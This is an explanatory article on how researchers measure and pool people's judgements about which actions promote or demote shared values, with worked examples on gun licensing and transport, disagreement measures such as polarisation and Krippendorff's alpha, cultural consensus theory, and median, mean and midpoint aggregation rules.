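# Pooling people's judgements about which actions promote or demote a value

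## What it means to say that an action promotes or demotes a value

People who share a value often disagree about which actions promote or demote it. For example, two neighbours may both care about security, but one thinks gun control promotes it while the other thinks gun control demotes it, because he believes people are secure when they can defend themselves with a gun. *Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) uses this example to show the problem with describing a population's values by listing them. Both neighbours would tick "security" on a questionnaire, so the list would show agreement and miss their disagreement about gun control.

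Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022) give a milder example in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, about respect at a funeral. According to the paper, people in Western cultures think that wearing black promotes respect and not wearing it demotes respect, whereas Asian cultures judge dress differently and may favour white. This generalises about very large and varied populations, but as in the guns example, people disagree about whether the same action promotes or demotes the same value.

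A small body of research covers how to combine such judgements into something that can represent a group. It draws on ethics, computer science and social choice theory, which is the study of how to turn many people's opinions into a collective one. Researchers usually call this task value system aggregation. Abia Alonso and colleagues treat it as the last step of a process in which researchers first identify the values that matter to a decision and then estimate what each person thinks about those values.

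### Links, interpretations and priorities

A link judgement is one person's judgement of how far an action promotes or demotes a value. Lera-Leri and colleagues write it as a number from −1 (the action fully demotes the value) to +1 (it fully promotes the value). A person's link judgements for one value, across all the actions under discussion, make up that person's interpretation of the value. Interpreting security therefore means rating a list of actions, which a person can do without defining the word.

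The interpretations can be arranged in a value-action matrix, with a row for each value and a column for each action. The table below shows two such matrices side by side, with invented numbers, for the two neighbours, Ana and Ben. Their town is considering stricter gun licensing and more police patrols.

| | Ana: licensing | Ana: patrols | Ben: licensing | Ben: patrols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | +0.8 | +0.4 | −0.6 | +0.5 |
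| Freedom | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.9 | −0.3 |

The table doesn't show Ana's and Ben's priorities, which are the weights they give each value relative to the others, such as security relative to freedom. Interpretations and priorities together make up a person's value system.

The separation matters because a difference in either part can lead people to different decisions. Suppose that Ana and Ben both give security a weight of 0.7 and freedom a weight of 0.3, and that each scores an action by multiplying every rating by the weight of its value and adding the results. Ana's score for licensing is 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.50, and her score for patrols is 0.19. Ben's scores are −0.69 for licensing and 0.26 for patrols, so he ranks the two measures in the opposite order. Changing his priorities would not make Ben favour licensing, since both of his ratings for it are negative and any weighted average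 of them falls between −0.9 and −0.6. Ana would oppose licensing if she gave security a weight below 0.2. A vote against licensing is therefore weak evidence of the voter's value system, since it could come from someone with Ben's links or from someone with Ana's links and a strong preference for freedom.

Other papers use different formats for the same idea. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, put the actions in the rows and the values in the columns, and use ratings from 1 to 7 in their main example. Their priorities are weights that sum to one, as in the calculation above. Lera-Leri and colleagues compare values in pairs instead, with 0.5 for indifference, so a person who prefers environmental protection to economic development might give that preference a grade of 0.75. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*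 (2025) treats a value as a label that takes on a specific meaning in each domain, and calls that meaning a grounding. A grounding ranks the options under each value, with ties allowed, and needs no numbers. People probably find ranking easier than scoring, but a ranking can show that licensing is better for security than patrols without showing whether either one promotes security.

A drawback of scores is the number of questions they require. With ten values and fifty proposals, each person must make 500 link judgements, not counting questions about priorities. Abia Alonso and colleagues count this among the main drawbacks of letting everyone have a personal interpretation, because researchers must then estimate judgements as well as preferences.

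### Doing and not doing

Lera-Leri and colleagues double the number of questions again by giving each person two ratings for every pair of value and action, one for performing the action and one for not performing it. Abia Alonso and colleagues do the same. In their example of a traffic accident, helping rates +1 for benevolence and failing to help rates −1.

In that example the second number is the first with its sign changed, and if this always held, nobody would need to ask for it. The reason to ask comes from moral philosophy. Lera-Leri and colleagues take the idea from the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who in 1963 classified acts by whether they are good or bad to do and also by whether they are good or bad not to do. In this scheme, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002), duties are good to do and bad not to do, prohibited acts are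 bad to do and good not to do, and indifferent acts are neither good to do nor bad not to do. Other acts are good to do but not bad not to do, such as throwing oneself on a grenade to save others or, on a wide reading, doing a small favour. Philosophers call these acts supererogatory, meaning that they go beyond duty. Chisholm also allowed for the reverse, acts that are bad to do but not good not to do. Convincing examples are scarce, according to *Supererogation*, which offers the trivial one of lingering at a restaurant table while others wait.

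A favour might thus rate +0.5 for kindness when someone does it and 0 when nobody does, which a single number cannot record. But researchers do not always have data for both ratings. The European survey to which Lera-Leri and colleagues applied their method had no questions about refraining from the actions, so they set the rating for not performing each action to the negative of the rating for performing it. This is a reasonable stopgap for some actions, but it treats every good act as a duty, so skipping the favour would rate −0.5.

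Chisholm's scheme, as the Encyclopedia presents it, grades acts without reference to any particular value, such as kindness or security. The formal work needs to grade them relative to each value, because the same act can be good to do from the standpoint of one value and bad from that of another, as patrols are for Ana.

### Four sources of disagreement

When two people give different ratings, the reason can't be determined from the numbers alone. A disagreement about links can have at least three distinct causes, and a disagreement about priorities can be mistaken for a disagreement about links.

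People may disagree about what an action causes. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues imagine four friends choosing between a private car and car sharing, who rate both options for power, tradition and safety. One friend rates the private car only 3 out of 7 for safety, and car sharing 5, because he thinks he drives badly. Someone with a better opinion of his driving would rate the car higher while meaning the same thing by "safety". Accident records, or an hour as his passenger, might bring their ratings closer.

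Such evidence would not help if the two people meant different things by the word. Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest that "security" in the gun debate covers two values, personal security and public security, which researchers could list separately. Supporters of gun regulation would then prefer public security to personal security, and supporters of gun ownership would prefer the reverse. This would neatly turn a disagreement about links into one about priorities, but only if both sides accept the split and agree on what serves each half. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes a similar ambiguity in "fairness". Some people apply the word only to processes, such as whether an AI system has a harmful bias, while others also apply it to outcomes, including who gains and who loses from the technology.

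Context is another source of disagreement. Abia Alonso and colleagues note that a society with many older citizens might do more for welfare by investing in healthcare than in education, and that the reverse might hold for a younger society. Two people who rate "spend more on schools" with different societies in mind will give different numbers, and the conflict disappears once they know which society the question is about. Abia Alonso and colleagues therefore make each rating depend on a context as well as an action. The funeral example may also be about context. If both mourners think that respect means following the customs of the bereaved family, then wearing black promotes respect at one funeral and wearing white promotes it at another, and the mourners don't disagree. Lera-Leri and colleagues present the example as a difference of interpretation. Since their ratings depend only on an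 action and a value, the two mourners would have opposite ratings for "wearing black" whether they differed in interpretation or in context.

People can agree on every link between an action and a value and still have different priorities. The friend who drives badly gives safety a weight of 0.6, and power and tradition 0.2 each. With these weights, his ratings add up to 4.4 for car sharing and 3.6 for the private car. Another of the four friends gives power and tradition 0.4 each and safety 0.2. If the bad driver adopted those weights but kept his own ratings of how each option affects safety, power and tradition, he would choose the private car, by 4.2 to 3.8.

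The gun-control dispute could be about any of the first three things. Ben may believe that licensing leaves law-abiding people defenceless against armed criminals, which is a claim about effects. He may mean personal security where Ana means public security, or he may be thinking of a remote farm where the police take an hour to arrive. His rating is −0.6 in each case, so a method that uses only the rating will treat a mistake about the facts the same as a considered view of what security is.

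People who agree on what a value means may still disagree about which actions promote or demote it. Abia Alonso and colleagues say that in traffic planning almost everyone will connect security with the probability of an accident, and they conclude that researchers in that field could assume one set of link judgements for everybody. That conclusion seems hasty. The four fictional friends, who are also judging a form of transport, rate the private car 7, 3, 3 and 1 for safety. Real people can also agree that safety means fewer accidents and still hold very different beliefs about which option leads to fewer.

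### Rankings, placeholders and beliefs

Computer scientists worked with values long before they measured the links between values and actions. In Trevor Bench-Capon's value-based argumentation, developed in the early 2000s, each argument promotes a value and each audience has its own ranking of values. An attack on an argument fails with any audience that ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. Suppose one speaker defends gun control in the name of security and another attacks it in the name of freedom. An audience that puts security first can keep the defence, while one that puts freedom first must give it up. This explains how reasonable people can hear the same arguments and reach different conclusions. But no ranking of values can separate Ana and Ben, because both argue from security. Lera-Leri and colleagues make a related criticism of earlier formal value systems,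 including Bench-Capon's. They say that most left out the link between values and actions, and that one that included the link did not quantify it.

Lera-Leri and colleagues cite Gabriel for the idea that people interpret a shared value differently, and they report him as defining values as placeholders for different interpretations of shared principles. Gabriel uses the word more warily, to question an apparent consensus. He discusses a comparison of 84 documents on AI ethics, in which Jobin and colleagues (2019) found convergence on five principles, including transparency, privacy, and justice and fairness. He then asks whether the parties really agree on what the terms mean, or whether the terms work as "placeholders" that conceal disagreement. Lera-Leri and colleagues make what he raises as a doubt part of the definition of a value.

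With this change, a value-action matrix represents only what people believe a value such as security requires. Gabriel describes values, roughly, as facts about what is good or bad and what people ought to promote, but leaves open whether such objective facts exist. If they do, people can be wrong about what security requires. Gabriel accepts that in practice one has to work with beliefs about value rather than value itself, and the same is true for anyone who pools link judgements.

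### Who needs a pooled answer

Abia Alonso and colleagues mainly have city councils in mind as users. In participatory budgeting, residents propose projects and vote on them, and the council funds the winners from a fixed sum. An atlas of such schemes counted more than 10,000 worldwide in 2021. Few residents take part. Even in Paris, which runs one of the most successful schemes, only 137,622 people voted in 2023, about 6.5 per cent of residents. Low turnout tends to favour wealthier citizens, so a council might want to consider the votes alongside an estimate of what the whole population values. To do that, it needs to know whether people think each project would promote or demote those values. A survey body needs the same kind of information to report how people in a country think religion bears on divorce. The designers of a decision system need it too, because they have to choose whose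 ratings to put into the system.

There are three broad ways to handle disagreement about which actions promote or demote a value, and the choice depends partly on how far apart people's judgements are. Lera-Leri and colleagues pool everyone's judgements into one interpretation of the value for the whole group. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues keep several interpretations, each for a set of people whose views are close enough for all of them to accept it. The third way is to settle the value's meaning first. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a near-consensus on meaning and lets only priorities vary. For disputes as polarised as the one over guns, Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest getting people to agree on a common definition before anyone counts their judgements.

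## Measuring how far people disagree about the links

To find out whether a dispute is as polarised as the one over guns, researchers first have to collect link judgements. They can ask people for them, or infer them from attitude surveys or from people's choices and written reasons. Each method has a typical error, and these errors can make people seem further apart or closer together than they are.

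### Asking people directly

The simplest method is to name an action and a value and ask how far the action promotes or demotes the value. As early as 1956, Rosenberg's *Cognitive structure and attitudinal affect* studied how far people think a policy helps or blocks each value. The social psychologist Vladimir Ponizovskiy calls such judgements value-instantiating beliefs. His dissertation, *Value-Instantiating beliefs* (2021), defines them as the perceived consequences of an action, object or event for a basic value. This definition fits Ben if he thinks licensing will leave people defenceless, but it fits the funeral less well, since mourners may think that wearing black expresses respect rather than causing it. The dissertation reports three studies with 4,459 participants in all, and one of the studies validated a questionnaire for measuring these beliefs.

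Such questions are hard to word. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* (Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of writing poetry, which most people would probably call creative. The standard psychological theory of values places creativity close to independence of thought, but people would be confused to hear that writing poetry is a way to "form their views independently". Questions that use everyday words such as "creativity" are easier to answer, but measures of such specific values are harder to compare across countries than measures of the broad motives behind them.

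Direct ratings are also prone to a halo effect. A resident who wants more police patrols may rate them highly for security, freedom and everything else, without considering each value separately. Supporters and opponents of patrols will then seem to disagree about what several values require, when they disagree only about whether they want patrols. One warning sign is a column of the value-action matrix with nearly the same number in every row.

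Researchers can ask people to name actions instead of supplying them. Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018) did this in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, with 189 people in Brazil, 214 in India and 227 in the United Kingdom, most of them students. For each of four values from a set of 23, participants described situations in which the value matters and what people do in them. Roughly 30 to 40 people per country therefore wrote about each value.

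Few examples were common even within one country. Only seven examples in Brazil and seven in the United Kingdom came from at least half of the people writing about a value, and no example in India did. Some examples were also much more common in one country than in another. For protecting the environment, 62 per cent of Brazilian participants mentioned putting rubbish in a bin, compared with 3 per cent of Indians. For creativity, 57 per cent of British participants mentioned art, compared with 6 per cent of Indians.

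These figures come from open questions, which measure what comes to mind first, so they overstate disagreement about links if researchers treat every omission as a rejection. Someone who mentions recycling but not saving water may still agree that saving water protects the environment. A second study by Hanel and colleagues suggests that people accept many examples they would not have thought of. The researchers gave 427 Brazilian and 250 British students a set of 138 behaviours, most of them from the first study. For each behaviour, the students chose the value it fitted best from a list of six, or answered "don't know". A behaviour counted as correctly matched if significantly more students chose its original value than any other answer. By this standard, the Brazilians matched 94 of 138 behaviours and the British 110 of 137, and both groups matched 86 of the same behaviours.

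Large differences remained for five behaviours. For "living your own life and not following the crowd", 83 per cent of the British students chose freedom, while 84 per cent of the Brazilians chose self-discipline and only 1 per cent chose freedom. But the students could choose only one value, so a Brazilian who chose self-discipline may also have thought the behaviour promotes freedom. Only a separate rating for each value would have shown this.

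### Inferring links from attitudes

Large surveys seldom ask about links, but many ask how important people find certain values and what they think of certain practices. If people who care more about security also favour patrols more, a researcher can infer that people generally think patrols promote security. The usual measure is a slope, the change in attitude that goes with each extra point of importance people give the value.

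Ponizovskiy and colleagues tested this reasoning in an experiment with 1,724 people, about four-fifths of them in the United States. Participants answered 57 questions about their values and then read three short stories, each about a possible action. For each story, the researchers randomly assigned one of three versions. One described the action as promoting a particular value, another as demoting that value, and a neutral version did neither. In the first story, an immigrant applies for a job in IT. The promoting version added that he had suffered discrimination on the labour market, and the demoting version instead mentioned accusations of sexual harassment. The table gives the slopes for attitude, which participants rated on a seven-point scale.

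| Action | Value | Promoting version | Demoting version | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring the immigrant | Equality and justice for all | +0.46 | −0.32 | +0.30 |
| Sharing a ride with a stranger | Personal security | +0.22 | −0.28 | −0.31 |
| Taking a training course | Following rules | +0.16 | −0.08 | +0.16 |

The slope changed sign in all three stories. People who cared more about justice were more willing to hire the victim of discrimination and less willing to hire the man accused of harassment. The neutral versions also produced clear slopes, which the researchers had not expected. They think participants relied on their own prior beliefs, for instance that riding with strangers is unsafe.

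One objection is that the versions changed the facts, since an applicant accused of harassment differs from one who has suffered discrimination. Ponizovskiy and colleagues reply that people who follow different media really do see the same thing this differently. That is plausible, but it limits the result to disagreements about what an action involves or causes. The experiment did not test people who agree on the facts but disagree about what justice requires.

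The main error in using this method is to mistake strong disagreement for indifference, since both can produce a flat slope. Suppose half the people surveyed had heard the promoting version of the first story and half the demoting one. The overall slope would be about (0.46 − 0.32) / 2, or 0.07, and a researcher might conclude that people see almost no connection between justice and hiring the applicant, when in fact both halves see a strong connection, in opposite directions.

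A slope also describes a group, so it cannot fill in one person's matrix. Filling it in from the person's attitude instead brings back the halo effect in a stronger form. For example, someone who opposes divorce only because of its effect on children would be recorded as believing that it demotes religious faith. Behaviour is an even weaker guide than attitudes. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* notes that studies generally find weak to moderate effects of values on behaviour, and that even these may be overestimates because many studies ask people to describe their own behaviour in general terms.

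### Inferring links from choices and reasons

A choice is easier to interpret when the person explains it. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) used a Dutch consultation in which 1,376 people divided 100 points among six energy policies. Of these people, 876 gave written reasons for at least one choice, and annotators marked the values that the reasons mentioned. To estimate each person's priorities, the researchers first linked values to policies. They gave everyone the same starting matrix, with a 1 wherever at least 20 of the written reasons for a policy mentioned the value and a 0 elsewhere. They then scored each value by adding up the points that the person had given to the policies linked to it.

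This worked badly with choices alone. The starting matrix linked cost-effectiveness to all six policies, so cost-effectiveness ranked first or joint first for every participant, however they had divided their points. Errors in the assumed links had distorted the estimated priorities. Liscio and colleagues therefore used participants' reasons to correct each person's matrix. If someone's reason for a policy mentioned one value but not another that ranked higher in the estimate, the method deleted the link between the policy and the higher-ranked value. Two human evaluators also judged a selection of participants. When the evaluators agreed with each other, the best combination of choices and reasons matched their judgement 2.64 times as often as choices alone did.

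The corrected matrices have their own typical error, which is to record a link as absent when a participant didn't mention it. A participant who writes one hurried line about cost loses links that she might have confirmed if asked. The consultation also asked people only for reasons supporting policies they had given points to, so nobody had a chance to write that a policy demotes a value, and the matrix of ones and zeros has no entry for demotion.

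Some of the apparent disagreement among participants may come from how readers interpret their answers. The two evaluators judged which of two values mattered more to a participant. They agreed on 122 of the 269 comparisons they both made (45 per cent). This gives a kappa of 0.247, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They were judging priorities rather than links, but anyone who infers links from text faces a similar problem.

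Labelling a text with a value can also hide disagreement. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Armchair peacekeepers* (2023) compared what Russian supporters and opponents of the war in Ukraine write about. Peace was the second most popular theme in both camps, but they disagreed about how the war affects it. Neither the label "peace" nor a list of values would show this disagreement, so an annotator also needs to mark whether the text presents an action as promoting or demoting the value.

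### From ratings to a measure of disagreement

Even when the ratings for one action and one value are good, their average shows little about how much people disagree. If ten people all answer 0, they agree completely and their mean is 0. The mean is also 0 for ten people who split evenly between +1 and −1, though they disagree about as much as they could. The table uses three measures to compare these two groups with two other groups of ten.

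| Ten answers | Mean | Largest camp | Variance | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Five at +1, five at −1 | 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Five at +0.7, five at −0.7 | 0 | 50% | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Two each at −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1 | 0 | 40% | 0.50 | 0.32 |

The largest camp is the share of people on the majority side, counting "promotes", "demotes" and "neither" as the possible sides:

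share = max(n₊, n₀, n₋) / n

Here n₊, n₀ and n₋ are the numbers of positive, zero and negative ratings. This figure is easy to understand, but it treats a rating of +0.1 the same as one of +1.

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

variance = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

On a scale from −1 to +1, this measure cannot exceed 1. It takes strength into account. However, its value is nearly the same for the last two groups in the table, even though one is split into two opposed camps and the other is spread evenly over the scale.

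A polarisation index separates them. The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray proposed a family of such indices in 1994, and one member of it, scaled to run from 0 to 1, is

P = 2 Σᵢ Σⱼ πᵢ² πⱼ |yᵢ − yⱼ|

where πᵢ is the share of people who give the answer yᵢ. Squaring one of the shares gives extra weight to answers that many people have in common, so P is 0.70 for the two camps and 0.32 for the even spread. The index works best on a scale with a few fixed answers. If people can answer 0.68 or 0.71, someone has to decide which answers are close enough to count as one camp, and P depends on that decision.

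To compare two people over many values and actions, one can add up the differences between their matrices, A and B:

d(A, B) = ( Σ |A(v, a) − B(v, a)|ᵖ )^(1/p)

The sum runs over every value v and action a. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) uses distances of this form between each person and a group's consensus. With the exponent p set to 1, the distance between Ana and Ben is 1.4 + 0.1 + 0.7 + 0, or 2.2. The average per rating is 0.55 out of a possible 2, and well over half of the total comes from their ratings of licensing for security.

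If people have only ranked the actions, the Kemeny distance can replace this formula. It adds 2 for each pair of actions that two people put in opposite orders, and 1 for each pair that only one of them ties. Ana and Ben rank licensing and patrols in opposite orders for both security and freedom, so their distance is 4, the highest possible with two actions and two values. But Ana rates the two actions almost equally for freedom, at −0.2 and −0.3, which shows that rankings can make a slight difference of opinion look like complete opposition.

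Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that researchers often use to check whether annotators agree, compares the disagreement with what chance would produce:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

For ratings like these, Dₒ is the average squared difference between two people's ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the data, whatever the item. Alpha is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. For Ana and Ben, Dₒ is 0.615 and Dₑ is about 0.684, so alpha is about 0.10. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.80. Those thresholds are for annotators who are supposed to apply the same instructions. Residents have no such instructions, so a low alpha may mean that their views really do differ.

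Alpha also requires several actions. With a single action, Dₒ and Dₑ are equal, so the group split between +1 and −1 gets an alpha of 0. For the ten people who all answer 0, both are zero and alpha is undefined, even though they agree perfectly.

### Testing for a shared answer key

These measures describe how far apart people are. Cultural consensus theory also addresses whether their answers look like imperfect copies of one shared answer key. A. Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder set it out in *Culture as Consensus* (1986). Anthropologists often ask people about their culture without knowing the right answers, so they cannot mark the responses. Romney, Weller and Batchelder instead estimated how well each person knows the culture's answers from how often people agree with one another.

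The method starts with a list of questions that have the same fixed options, such as "Does this measure promote security, yes or no?" for forty measures. The model assumes that person i knows the group's answer to any question with probability Dᵢ, called the person's competence, and otherwise guesses evenly among the L options. Two people then give the same answer either because both know it or by luck. The expected share of questions on which they match is

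Mᵢⱼ = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ) / L

Rearranging this removes the effect of luck and leaves the product of the two competences:

(L × Mᵢⱼ − 1) / (L − 1) = DᵢDⱼ

Suppose that three residents answer the yes-or-no questions. The first and second match on 86 per cent of them, the first and third on 72.5 per cent, and the second and third on 70 per cent. The corrected figures are 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives 0.81, which is the square of the first resident's competence. The first resident's competence is therefore 0.9, and the same method gives 0.8 and 0.5 for the other two, all without an answer key.

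With three people, there are as many competences to estimate as match rates, so the model has little chance of failing to fit them. With more people, the match rates outnumber the competences, and one set of competences has to reproduce them all. Researchers check this with factor analysis, which finds the fewest underlying patterns that explain the table of corrected matches. By a common rule of thumb, they treat the group as sharing one key if the first pattern explains at least three times as much as the second and nobody's competence is negative.

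If the group passes, researchers can estimate the key, giving more weight to more competent people. Someone with a competence of 0.9 gives the group's answer 95 per cent of the time, including lucky guesses, so the odds that their answer matches the group's are 19 to 1. For a competence of 0.5, the odds are 3 to 1. If the first resident, whose competence is 0.9, says that patrols promote security and two people with a competence of 0.5 say that they don't, the odds are 19 to 9 that the group's answer is yes. The estimated key can therefore go against the majority on some questions. "Competence" here means only closeness to the group's answers, so a group can pass the test while sharing a mistake.

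The method assumes that one answer key applies to everybody. It also assumes that, apart from the key, people answer independently, which would be false if neighbours filled in their forms together or a party had told its supporters what to say. Each person's competence must be the same for every question, which is doubtful if the list mixes street lighting with encryption law. Finally, people who are unsure must guess yes and no equally often, because those who always guess yes will match one another for reasons unrelated to the key.

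A group can fail the test in different ways. Suppose it splits into two equal camps, and every member has a competence of 0.9 on their own camp's key. If the two keys are unrelated, members of different camps match only by chance, and the analysis finds two patterns of equal size. If the keys are exact opposites, a single pattern explains the whole table, so the group passes the three-to-one rule, but half of the competences come out negative. A dispute like the one over guns could look like this, so the test needs both the three-to-one rule and the check for negative competences. If everyone is guessing, the corrected matches are all near zero and no pattern stands out.

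If the judgements fail the test, a pooled interpretation would therefore not estimate one shared answer. Failure does not by itself show that there are two or more camps, since violating the other assumptions can also cause it. Passing the test does not show that people agree about every action, either. A town might share an answer key for 49 measures and be evenly split over gun licensing. That one split would barely affect the match rates, so it is worth also calculating the variance or polarisation for each action.

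For numerical ratings, researchers often replace the match rates with correlations between people. This is risky for link judgements because a correlation ignores the level of the ratings. If Ana rates three measures +0.8, +0.6 and +0.4 and Ben rates them −0.4, −0.6 and −0.8, their ratings correlate perfectly, even though Ana thinks all three promote the value and Ben thinks all three demote it. Sorting the ratings into "promotes", "neither" and "demotes" before the test avoids the problem.

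### Careless answers and misunderstood questions

People who click through a survey without reading it add to every measure of disagreement. Researchers can catch some of them with simple rules, ideally fixed before they see the data. Ponizovskiy and colleagues excluded 29 people who failed both attention checks or gave the same answer to at least 50 of the 57 questions about values. The table of corrected matches also helps distinguish careless respondents from a dissenting minority, whose members match one another well. A careless respondent matches everyone about as often as expected by chance.

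Researchers can estimate how much of the variance is noise by asking people the same questions again after a few weeks. If people's underlying views have not changed, and the errors in their two answers are independent, the variance of the noise is half the average squared difference between the answers. Suppose the ratings of licensing have a variance of 0.40 and the squared difference between first and second answers averages 0.20. Then 0.10 of the variance is noise and 0.30 is stable disagreement. The estimate of the noise will be too low if people remember their first answers.

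People can give stable answers and still understand the question differently. The Indian participants in the study by Hanel and colleagues wrote in English, and the researchers struggled to interpret many of their responses. Earlier questionnaires at the same university had given reliable results, so the researchers suspected that the students' English was good enough for rating scales but not for open questions. They left India out of the second study. The lack of a widely shared example in the Indian data is therefore weak evidence that Indians disagree.

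A rating of 0 is ambiguous, even when people answer in their first language. It may mean that patrols have no effect on security, that their good and bad effects cancel out, or that the person doesn't know. A separate "don't know" option removes the third meaning. Liscio and colleagues gave this option to their evaluators, who used it in 281 of 1,047 comparisons.

Researchers can also go back to people whose answers seem to conflict. Liscio and colleagues propose starting with the people whose choices imply priorities most different from those implied by their written reasons, and asking them whether the reasons have been read correctly. Researchers can then correct any misreading, and people who really were inconsistent can reconsider. Liscio and colleagues tested this order only in a simulation that used existing annotations in place of people's replies, and it did no better than choosing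 people at random.

Finally, researchers can give everyone the same description of the action and its setting before asking for ratings, because descriptions can change ratings considerably. In the experiment by Ponizovskiy and colleagues, participants rated the shared ride 5.84 for safety on a seven-point scale when reviews called the driver extremely careful, and 3.80 when reviews suggested that he had been partying before the trip. If Ana's and Ben's ratings of licensing converged after both read the same account of its likely effects, their dispute was largely about facts or context. If the ratings stayed apart, and both could restate the question and the account correctly, there would be much stronger evidence that they really disagree about what security requires.

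## One pooled interpretation: the majority, the average and the compromise

The best argument for a single pooled interpretation is that a council has to decide whether to fund patrols even if residents really disagree about what security requires. If nobody pools the residents' ratings, the decision will probably reflect what an official, or whoever designed the scoring system, thinks patrols do for security. A pooling rule treats every resident's ratings the same way and produces a complete value-action matrix, which the council can use to score every proposal on its list. Anyone who has the ratings can also check the result by repeating the calculation, which isn't possible with an official's private judgement.

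In their 2024 paper, Lera-Leri and colleagues add that a group will accept a pooled result more readily if the rule behind it has good formal properties. Two such properties are anonymity (swapping two residents' matrices leaves the result unchanged) and monotonicity (raising one person's rating never lowers the pooled rating). Abia Alonso and colleagues compare pooling with discussion and find practical advantages too. Pooling needs no meetings and always gives the same result for the same ratings, while the outcome of a discussion depends on who is present and may suffer from groupthink. They also warn that pooling may impose an outcome where discussion would encourage people to compromise voluntarily.

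Many rules have these properties, however, and they can give very different results.

### Minimising the distance to everyone

Lera-Leri and colleagues look for the matrix that is closest to everyone's matrices taken together. Let xᵢ(v, a) be person i's rating of action a for value v, y(v, a) the pooled rating, and wᵢ the person's weight. The pooled matrix is the one that minimises

U = ( Σᵢ Σᵥ Σₐ wᵢ |xᵢ(v, a) − y(v, a)|ᵖ )^(1/p)

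The weights are all 1 if everyone counts equally. If the "people" are countries, the weights could be their populations. If there are separate ratings for not performing an action, each adds its own term. A separate step pools the priorities with the same kind of formula, possibly with a different exponent p.

For any finite p, this problem can be solved one cell of the matrix at a time. The outer root makes no difference, since whatever minimises the sum also minimises its root. Each term in the sum contains only one pooled rating, so the best y for one cell does not depend on the other cells. The pooled rating of patrols for security, for example, depends only on how people rated patrols for security.

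This makes the method easy to compute and inspect, but it can lose something everyone agrees on. Suppose three residents rate cameras, street lighting and patrols for security. Each gives +1 to a different measure and 0 to the other two, so all three residents think exactly one measure works. The median in every cell is 0, so the pooled interpretation with p = 1 is that no measure works. The mean is about 0.33 in every cell, which implies that every measure works a little.

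### The median, the mean and the midpoint

Within a single cell, the task is to choose the number y that minimises Σᵢ wᵢ|xᵢ − y|ᵖ.

With p = 1, this is the total distance from y to the ratings. Raising y slightly brings it closer to every rating above it and takes it further from every rating below it, by the same small amount. The total falls as long as there is more weight above y than below, and stops falling at the median, where the two sides balance. With an even number of equally weighted people, every number between the two middle ratings gives the same minimum total.

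With p = 2, the total is a sum of squares. Setting its derivative to zero gives Σᵢ wᵢ(xᵢ − y) = 0, and so

y = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

which is the weighted mean.

For any finite p above 1, the derivative gives a more general condition:

Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − y)^(p−1) over ratings above y = Σ wᵢ(y − xᵢ)^(p−1) over ratings below y

One can think of each person as pulling the pooled rating towards their own. With p = 2, the pull is proportional to the distance between the two ratings. With p = 3, it is proportional to the square of that distance, so someone twice as far away pulls four times as hard. As p approaches 1, the pulls become equal and only the total weight on each side matters.

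As p grows without limit, the people furthest away come to outweigh everyone else, and the distance U becomes the largest single gap between anyone's rating and the pooled one. In one cell, that gap is the larger of x_max − y and y − x_min. It is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

y = (x_max + x_min) / 2

the midpoint between the extremes. The weights disappear as well. Moving wᵢ inside the absolute value turns it into wᵢ^(1/p), which approaches 1 for every positive weight as p grows. At p = ∞, a country of 300,000 people counts for as much as one of 80 million.

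At p = ∞, the problem no longer splits into a separate problem for each cell, because only the largest gap in the whole matrix counts. The cell where people are furthest apart determines that gap, and the other pooled ratings can take any values that don't create a larger one. The midpoint is the natural choice in every cell because the results for finite p approach it as p grows, but a computer may return another value. In the European results of Lera-Leri and colleagues, for example, one pooled rating at p = ∞ is 0.23, although the midpoint of the countries' ratings in that cell is about 0.16.

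Lera-Leri and colleagues use linear programming for p = 1 and p = ∞. Other values of p, apart from 2, have no simple formula, so they use iteratively reweighted least squares. The basic form of this method starts from the mean, multiplies each person's weight by their distance from it raised to the power p − 2, takes the weighted mean again, and repeats these steps until the answer stops changing. They chose a version that is guaranteed to converge.

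### Four friends and a private car

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues imagine four friends whose ratings show how much the exponent can matter. The table shows their pooled ratings of the private car for two of their three values, on a scale from 1 (worst) to 7 (best) and with equal weights.

| Value | Ratings | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 7, 3, 3, 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.87 | 4 |
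| Power | 7, 6, 2, 1 | anything from 2 to 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

For safety, the result rises steadily with p because the friend who answered 7 is furthest from the others. The figure for p = 3 comes from the balance condition, (7 − y)² = 2(y − 3)² + (y − 1)², which simplifies to y² = 15. The differences are small here, and any of these results would be a fair summary of a group that thinks the car is mediocre for safety.

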